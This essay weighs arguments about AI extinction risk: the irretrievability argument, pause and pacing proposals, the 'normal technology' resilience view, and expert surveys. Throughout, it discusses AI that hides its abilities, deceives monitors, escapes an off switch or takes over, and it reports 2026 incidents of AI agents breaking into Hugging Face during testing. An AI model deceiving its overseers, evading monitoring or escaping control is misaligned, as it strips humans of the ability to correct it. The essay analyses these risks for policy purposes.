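The management cycle depends on people surviving to learn from their mistakes, as aviation regulators learned from crashes, but nobody would be left to investigate a human extinction. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares the problem to space probes, which nobody can reach to repair after launch. NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidiser that leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth could fully reproduce. NASA could build more probes, but France had no second chance in 1940, when the German army avoided its border forts by coming through the Ardennes forest.

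The AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that even if people must succeed on the first critical try, they can learn a lot beforehand from experiments and failures (quoted by a commenter under *Irretrievability*). Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn something, but thinks weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones, just as lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you could trust them with a billion. Much depends on how far lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones, and nobody knows. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence for Christiano's view, because it did little damage and helped persuade Amodei to slow down.

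Safeguards against AI might also fail together. If three independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all three will fail only 1 time in 1,000. But if a single cause disables all of them 5% of the time, the chance of a complete failure is at least 5%. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami then flooded almost all the backup generators. Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. In 1982 engineers sent it a software update to help its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, including one to undo the mistake.

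An AI system's own intelligence could cause several safeguards to fail together. A system clever enough to recognise a test might also be able to deceive its monitors and copy itself beyond the reach of an off switch. Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries already look for common causes of failure, so this possibility is a reason to assess the risk more carefully and doesn't show that risk assessment is useless.

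A greater difficulty is that the hazard may adapt to the defences. MIRI expects a superintelligent adversary to hide its abilities until it can strike decisively. It also warns that developers who reject models with dangerous-looking reasoning may end up with models whose dangerous reasoning is harder to see. If so, passing a safety test means less than it appears to. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model is dangerous after it passes:

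odds after = odds before × P(pass given dangerous) / P(pass given safe)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and safe models always pass a safety test. If dangerous models pass only one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1%. If dangerous models have learned to pass every time, the chance stays at 10%. Security agencies manage adaptive opponents, such as terrorists and hackers, but those opponents are not much cleverer than the agencies.

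Unlike the risk from asteroids, the risk from AI also grows because people choose to build it. AI companies release more capable models every few months, and Amodei grants that commercial incentives can make the risks more acute. Safety measures can add to the risk if they reassure a company enough to build faster. The essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that people who accept a small risk of extinction once will keep finding reasons to accept it until extinction happens. If each new generation of AI carried a separate 1% chance of extinction, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations. The essay concludes that we should refuse the risk now. A commenter replied that the risk need not keep recurring, because success could bring lasting safety.

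This last feature also offers the most hope, because a handful of companies could stop building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

### Reviews that come too late

Even a quarterly review may be too slow. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to revise its forecasts every quarter. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the same three forecasters had hardly changed their timelines and were somewhat more confident in them.

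Less than three months later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, this implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

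They therefore consider it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development. They think companies are not on track to align an AI that can do their research, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. If the forecasters are right, AI could take over AI research between a government's review of its risk register in August 2026 and its next review a year later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow-moving political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

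These forecasts could be wrong. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and couldn't firmly explain why their model had failed. They were also forecasting what AI will be able to do, not whether it will kill anyone. But a forecast that changes this much in three months is a reason not to wait a year between reviews. Governments could review the risk monthly, or whenever a measurement crosses an agreed threshold. That would help only if someone had the power to act on the result immediately.

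### Ban, pause or pace

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that they can build it without destroying us. It thinks the research could take several generations. As a first step, it wants governments to create an "off switch" by tracking the necessary hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could shut the work down if they decided to. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* noted that Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer slower development as an option and think even Safe Superintelligence, a company started by the former OpenAI executive Ilya Sutskever, should close. Krueger also calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He thinks other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level, and that resilience efforts are meaningless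 if everyone dies.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

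Amodei asks for less than this, though more than he once did. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he had changed his mind, partly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and partly because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

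Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei insists that pacing development does not mean halting it. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Puel observes that no laboratory had previously committed to acting alone, but calls the measures modest.

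In November, Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates the longer period, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

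Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the only safe course is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that after reading about the 14 days, he decided he should have written 85 instead of 50. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial races are dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the head of the company that is winning.

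### What a risk manager could reply

Expected value works for high probabilities as well as low ones. If a dam had a 90% chance of failing this year, the calculation that justifies a spillway in ordinary times would justify draining the reservoir. A 90% chance of extinction means more than seven billion expected deaths, which would justify almost any precaution that worked. A much lower probability could still justify action. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for urgent research and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people develop technology they can't be confident of surviving. Some decision rules for irreversible losses don't use probabilities, but nobody who believes MIRI's estimate needs them. MIRI disagrees with ordinary risk managers at least as much about facts as about method.

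A ban can also be an ordinary response. Avoiding a risk is one of the four standard treatments, and regulators use it when they ground an aircraft or refuse to license a drug. Amodei wants governments to have the power to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this, though he expects bitter arguments over individual decisions because the science of assessing these risks is immature. A national regulator could enforce such decisions in its own country, but no existing body could impose them on every country.

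A ban would have drawbacks too. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because it would delay AI's benefits and authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warned that government action can destroy economic value, coerce sceptics who may turn out to be right, and make the original problem worse. He therefore wanted stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger before governments did anything drastic. MIRI doubts that such evidence would arrive in time. It also thinks it makes no difference which country builds superintelligence first, because the builder couldn't control it.

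Enforcing a ban could be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nuclear powers should be ready to attack countries that break it, and a reviewer in The Spectator (*The end is nigh*) thought this would stand "a huge chance" of starting a nuclear war. Suppose a ban removed all the extinction risk from AI but brought a 1% chance of a war that killed two billion people. That is 20 million expected deaths, the same as from a 0.25% chance of extinction. On those terms, someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% should accept the ban, and someone who puts it at 0.01% should refuse. The finality of extinction is a good reason not to wait for a first disaster, but it can't justify risking a nuclear war unless extinction is also reasonably likely.

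## The case for addressing specific harms and building resilience instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody has an estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction that is good enough to base policy on, and that governments don't need one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they propose that governments learn more about how people use AI and how it goes wrong, defend against particular dangers, and get better at coping with surprises.

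A "normal" technology in this sense can still cause harm, and it can transform how people live, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, not as something like a new species that may outgrow us. They don't think keeping it under control requires drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough.

### Why they expect slow change

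Inventing an AI method can be quick, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that building useful products with it and getting people to change how they work usually take decades. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around production lines, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. As Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, developers of such products have to wait for real-world failures to learn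 from, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

Slow adoption matters for extinction risk because an AI system would need both ability and power to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody could keep power from a superintelligence once it existed, so human survival would depend on its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can decide how much power to give AI. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off long before putting it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but they regard this as an engineering problem that other AI systems can help to solve.

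The AI Futures Project, which wrote the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, answered in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that cautious hospitals are a poor guide. Its example is the social network X, which released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, in July 2025. Grok declared itself "MechaHitler", X briefly took it down, and millions of people then went back to asking it questions. The takeover scenario mainly requires rapid adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model in its own research almost at once, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Slow adoption in hospitals is therefore weak evidence about the places where a loss of control would be most likely to start.

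### Acting without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor reject expected-value calculations for AI policy, mainly because, as they argued in an earlier essay, forecasters have no similar past events or precise model to work from. It is also unclear whether some policies would raise or lower the risk. And they think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong.

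They describe their forecast as the median outcome, with about equal chances that things turn out more or less extreme. A median forecast is a reasonable basis for an industrial strategy, but an odd one for thinking about disasters, because it leaves out unlikely events such as a house fire.

"AI as Normal Technology" classes catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Its example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which was always either going to hit the Earth or miss it, and more measurements settled which. The paper contrasts this with nuclear war, which depends on events that nobody can yet observe.

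This is why they want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Researchers know little about how criminals actually use AI, and the main database of AI incidents draws on news reports, so it reflects what journalists choose to cover. Governments could fund better research and require companies to report failures. They could also judge every AI policy partly by what they would learn from it. For example, letting anyone download a model allows outsiders to study its dangers, while keeping it on a company's servers makes it easier to see how people use it.

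The AI Futures Project objects most to putting a risk in the speculative category and then giving it low priority. It argues that the category makes no sense, because someone with perfect foresight would put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100%, as with the asteroid, and everyone else has to guess. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%. The damage AI might do to social trust is just as uncertain, yet Narayanan and Kapoor take it seriously.

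The AI Futures Project adds that the category would be dangerous even if it made sense. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others said this required too many unproven assumptions and that the world usually doesn't change very fast. The second group was careful but wrong, and the project thinks it mistakenly treated great uncertainty as a reason to feel safe.

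Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite recommend neglecting the risk, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it is interpreting them. But they do write that if AI is normal, inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press become far more important than the catastrophic risks. If someone gives a 10% chance that the assumptions behind the catastrophe are true, and thinks the risk of extinction is 30% if they are and zero if they are not, then today's risk is 3%, even though research may later show that it was zero all along. Similarly, a doctor who finds a lump doesn't put off the biopsy because the lump may turn out not to be cancer.

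The comparison partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the doctor orders a test before operating. It works less well if the lump is growing quickly. Astronomers had more than seven years before the asteroid YR4 could hit Earth, but AI companies keep building new systems while researchers study the existing ones. A policy of studying the risk before acting therefore depends on research moving faster than development.

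### Resilience, and the trouble with drastic measures

The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens distinguished four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which come before any harm, and liability and resilience, which deal with harm that happens anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience because they doubt that anyone can establish AI's risks in advance. Much of the work of building resilience still has to happen early, just as a town builds a flood wall and trains its rescue teams before it knows which year the river will rise.

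They group resilience policies into four kinds and judge that three of them would help whatever AI turns out to be:

| Kind of policy | Examples | If superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society | A free press; fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Build knowledge and capacity | Research on AI risks; technical experts in government | Still helps |
| Defend against known dangers | Early warning systems; protection for whistleblowers | Still helps |
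| Spread AI and its oversight | Open models; competition; several regulators | Might make it harder to control |

Many of the defences would sit outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for a sales campaign or a fraud, but spam filters and browser warnings can catch the fraud whoever wrote the email. Similarly, a terrorist who got advice from AI on making a biological weapon would still need materials and equipment, which governments can restrict.

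On this view, drastic measures would make things worse if AI is a normal technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay focuses on nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or bans on downloadable models. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive. Even if it succeeded, everyone would rely on a few companies' models. In the 2000s, a single worm could infect computers everywhere because so many ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could have similarly widespread effects. Fewer researchers would have the access they need to find it.

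The AI Futures Project is surprised by the claim that governments would cope better with emergencies if more people had powerful AI. It asks whether a government that had to cut off funds to terrorists quickly would find this easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also denies wanting to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. The warning about a few dominant companies applies much more to licensing than to the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because the ban would stop those companies too. The worry about intrusive enforcement applies to both licensing and a ban.

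Resilience also appeals to people concerned mainly with national competition. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents resilience and risk management as a core part of a competitive AI strategy.

### After the break-outs of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor had to reconsider some of this when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a position between those of many AI safety researchers, who saw the break-outs as proof that alignment was failing, and many security professionals, who saw them as a sign that companies had neglected basic precautions.

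Kapoor and Narayanan side mostly with the security professionals. They argue that known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, though controlling more capable agents will take new research. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and think extra money would achieve more if spent on control than on alignment. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent must be catastrophic. Instead, they say, governments and companies should identify each way agents could do serious harm and defend against it. They consider cyberattacks the most urgent threat, because agents can carry them out by themselves, and say biological weapons and military AI need separate defences.

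They concede that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing models, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also concede that, because AI's abilities are so uneven, they underestimated how quickly it could improve at particular things, such as hacking. In 2025 they thought automated tools for finding security flaws tended to favour defenders, but they now think AI may soon give attackers the advantage.

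The concession about development matters most. A year earlier, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had written that their central thesis was that risks are realised when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, so we needn't "fret as much" about how quickly its abilities grow. But the Hugging Face agents did their damage before anyone had deployed them. If development is dangerous too, society has fewer chances to intervene than Narayanan and Kapoor originally assumed, and the speed of progress matters more.

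They maintain that AI's misbehaviour will become visible before it becomes severe, which they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents of 2026 were far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. This is the most important claim in their case, because resilience depends on having warnings to learn from. But the evidence is weakened by the fact that agents that are bad at covering their tracks are the ones people catch. If any had hidden successfully, nobody could have counted them, and details of further break-outs were still emerging weeks after the first. The incidents therefore show only that some warnings come early.

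The two camps have also agreed on what would prove the normal-technology view wrong. In a joint statement published in November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they accepted that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. If companies developed and deployed such systems within a decade, the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful. None of them expected AI to discover new science independently by early 2029, but AI has already done so by solving famous open problems in mathematics. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are right, the view could fail within a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that no laboratory can build strong AGI without long experience in the outside world, although they admit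 that self-improving AI would make them more likely to be wrong.

Both camps support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. They also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical systems.

### Sceptics who would change the subject

Soon after the 2023 extinction statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that talk of extinction could draw attention from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. They thought AI would need people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, and so would have good reason to keep us alive. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and every step towards one would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. They compared the risk to an asteroid strike, on which society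 spends little. That low spending is sensible because of what asteroid surveys found, but nobody has done an equivalent survey for AI.

Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 prompted more of this criticism. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argued that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else, helped by a long tradition of stories about thinking machines. He thinks critics should challenge this framing rather than the probabilities. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC about a 10% chance of extinction, the interviewer could only say "Wow. Oh my god." In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) adds that people in the industry have mostly made bad predictions and that working there makes them less reliable.

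Ball is right that journalists should ask how anyone could know such a figure, but his point about bad predictions is only partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor have every reason to agree with him, yet they called Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts "eerily accurate" about the technology, though poor about its effects on society. Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Whether AI could kill everyone also doesn't depend on who first told the story.

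Some critics worry more about other problems. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, thinks anyone who blindly believes the warnings will miss the economic and social upheaval that AI may cause. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that fears about safety have taken over the public debate about once a year since 2023, and blames metaphors that make software sound like a mind. These arguments are about which problems deserve attention first, and they could all be right even if the risk of extinction were considerable.

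Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, raise a more philosophical objection. They argue that a truly general intelligence would notice when an instruction had become absurd and stop to question it. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, therefore treats the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of how limited AI still is. That description of the agents may be accurate, but a system that hacks well and can't tell when to stop is dangerous whether or not it counts as general. A system that did reflect on its instructions might still reach conclusions we wouldn't like.

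### Resilience when nobody survives

If resilience only meant recovering from disasters, it would be useless against extinction, as David Krueger says. Liability fails for the same reason, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the eventual bankruptcy of a careless company is little consolation if it takes civilisation down with it. But they also count measures that stop a shock from turning into a disaster. It helps to split the risk into steps:

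P(extinction) = P(shock) × P(loss of control given a shock) × P(no survivors given loss of control)

With AI, a shock might be a swarm of agents escaping from a laboratory. Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities are 20%, 10% and 50%, which makes the chance of extinction 1%. Better security for power grids, laboratories and computer networks might halve the second probability, which would cut the risk to 0.5%. Shelters and food stores are meant to reduce the third.

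Bunkers might protect people well from a pandemic that terrorists had made with AI's help, but they might not protect people from an AI that had taken control, because it could hunt down those inside. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic about AI doom since at least 2018, begins *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) with the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills most people with biological weapons and sends drones after those in bunkers and submarines. Pinker doesn't believe this scenario, but it illustrates how bunkers could fail. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that past genocides needed only low technology once the killers were in control.

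So resilience against a hostile AI has to work almost entirely before control is lost. Even then, it could fail if the defences relied on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to have powerful AI, which makes sense against criminals. But the AI Futures Project points out that if the attackers' and the defenders' systems are both misaligned, there is no defence. In the worst ending of its scenario, the United States and China use AI to guard against each other, and the two systems make a deal. Simpler protections, such as backup controls that work without a computer, would avoid this problem, though they are slower and cost more.

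In the last row of the table, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously encourage open models while staying ready to change course. A government can reverse a grant or a reporting rule within months, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If AI turned out not to be a normal technology, encouraging open models would do lasting harm, so the recommendation fails their own test that a policy should be safe to adopt even if its assumptions are wrong. A government that couldn't decide who was right could still adopt everything in the first three rows and wait for better evidence before encouraging anyone to release the most capable models.

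## How likely extinction is and whether the estimates can be trusted

Most published figures for extinction risk from AI come from a handful of surveys, and few of these asked about extinction alone. The table gives each group's median, so half the group answered higher and half lower. Superforecasters are people who have proved unusually accurate at predicting events a year or two ahead.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Period | Median |
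|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
| 2,778 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit for most | 5% or 10%, by wording |
| 11 people worried about AI | Spring 2023 | AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 20% |
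| 11 sceptics | Spring 2023 | The same | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| 29 AI experts | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| A panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

### Surveys of people in the field

The highest median comes from people who work on preventing the disaster. They were surveyed before a small meeting for leaders in the field, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The mean was 34%, well above the median, because nine people answered 70% or more.

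The organisers warned that most of the guests had already decided the risk deserved their attention. Similarly, theologians may know the arguments for God's existence better than anyone, but people who find them unconvincing seldom become theologians. One critic thought the guests represented only about 30% of the thinking even among people who worry about existential risk.

The question didn't mention AI, and it combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, in which people might survive but never regain control of their future. Combining the two can greatly change the figure. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. An AI safety researcher who discussed the results online put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague who gave a 25% chance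 of literal extinction if AI did take over. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance that AI takes over within ten years and humans go extinct within 300 years after that.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed a much broader group, the 2,778 researchers in the table, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment in any way, but 10% in a separate question about AI doing so because people couldn't control it. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Perhaps mentioning loss of control made it easier to imagine. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can double the median. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, asked only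 some participants specifically about the next 100 years, and the rest could have had any period in mind.

Only about 15% of the researchers invited to take part in the survey behind Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, did so. One reader of the paper suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had ignored the invitation. At least 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the most extreme case, where none of the researchers who stayed away would have given such a chance, the share among everyone invited would be about 6%. The true share is probably much closer to the survey's figure, but a large bias is still possible. The survey is also three years old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024, with results "coming soon".

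Researchers also sound less worried about extinction when they aren't asked for a probability. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let them state their concerns in their own words. Its main coder read thousands of replies and found that most of the worries were about more immediate, social problems. Someone can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still mention fraud or job losses first, so this finding is consistent with the 5% median. But it does suggest that researchers who gave a probability had often not thought much about the question.

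The newest forecasts come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. The median expert on its panel put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and at 10% if it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. The chances of this happening by 2030 were put at 0.08% and 1%. Much of the disagreement about risk may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and the AI Futures Project's November forecasts point towards the faster of these scenarios.

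The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. A newspaper could call that a catastrophe too, so a headline about the probability of an "AI catastrophe" means little unless the reader knows the minimum death toll it refers to.

### The tournament

In the most careful attempt to get reliable estimates, specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity from June to October 2022, with rewards for persuading each other (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Hardly anyone changed their mind. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 remained about eight times the superforecasters'.

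The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and rewarded those who did this best. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the best predictors gave lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, had a median of 0.24%. Superforecasters did better mainly because they could predict what other superforecasters would say, which may only show that they know each other well.

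Selection affected the tournament too. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who remained were unusually open to strange ideas.

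In a separate survey of the public, people's estimates were about a million times lower when they gave them as odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages. People seem to pick numbers between 1 and 99 when asked for a percentage, and to think of lotteries when asked for odds. An employee of the institute thought the format would matter less for experts, who had already considered the question, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a hundredfold effect could turn 3% into 0.03%.

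In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, debated and held video calls for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

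The two groups mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median forecast in each group was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in almost all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group reasoned from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Over the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery.

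Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

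Participants who did well on the short-term questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of extinction than those who did badly, so the superforecasters' underestimates on those questions give little reason to think they also underestimated the risk of extinction. Their answers to a later questionnaire give a better reason. Among those who completed it, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, but it rose to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. That now looks much more likely than it did in 2022, so their answers suggest a figure nearer 1%.

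### What counts as low

Comparing these estimates requires a common period. If the risk is the same every year, a total probability P over T years corresponds to a yearly probability of

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

The next table puts some of the estimates beside limits that American regulators and dam owners use.

| Event | Chance per year | About |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, at 10% over ten years (Evan Hubinger gave more) | 1.05% | 1 in 95 |
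| Extinction or disempowerment, at 25% before 2100 (safety leaders) | 0.39% | 1 in 260 |
| Extinction, at 5% over a century | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Extinction, at 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters) | 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Serious damage to a reactor core: US Nuclear Regulatory Commission benchmark | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release of radioactivity: the same commission's benchmark | 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 |
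| Failure of a dam: US Bureau of Reclamation guideline | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

Only the superforecasters put extinction below the dam limit, and that limit does not account for the number of deaths. A dam failure might kill a few hundred people, while extinction would kill eight billion. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams across the western United States, has a second guideline that does account for deaths: the yearly chance of failure multiplied by the likely number of deaths should stay below 0.001. A dam that would kill 100 people should therefore fail no more than once in 100,000 years. The same rule would allow a chance of extinction of about 1 in 8 trillion a year. The Bureau did not write the guideline for extinction, and nobody could show that any activity met that limit. But an engineer would want to know how many people could die before calling a risk of 1 in 20,000 "low".

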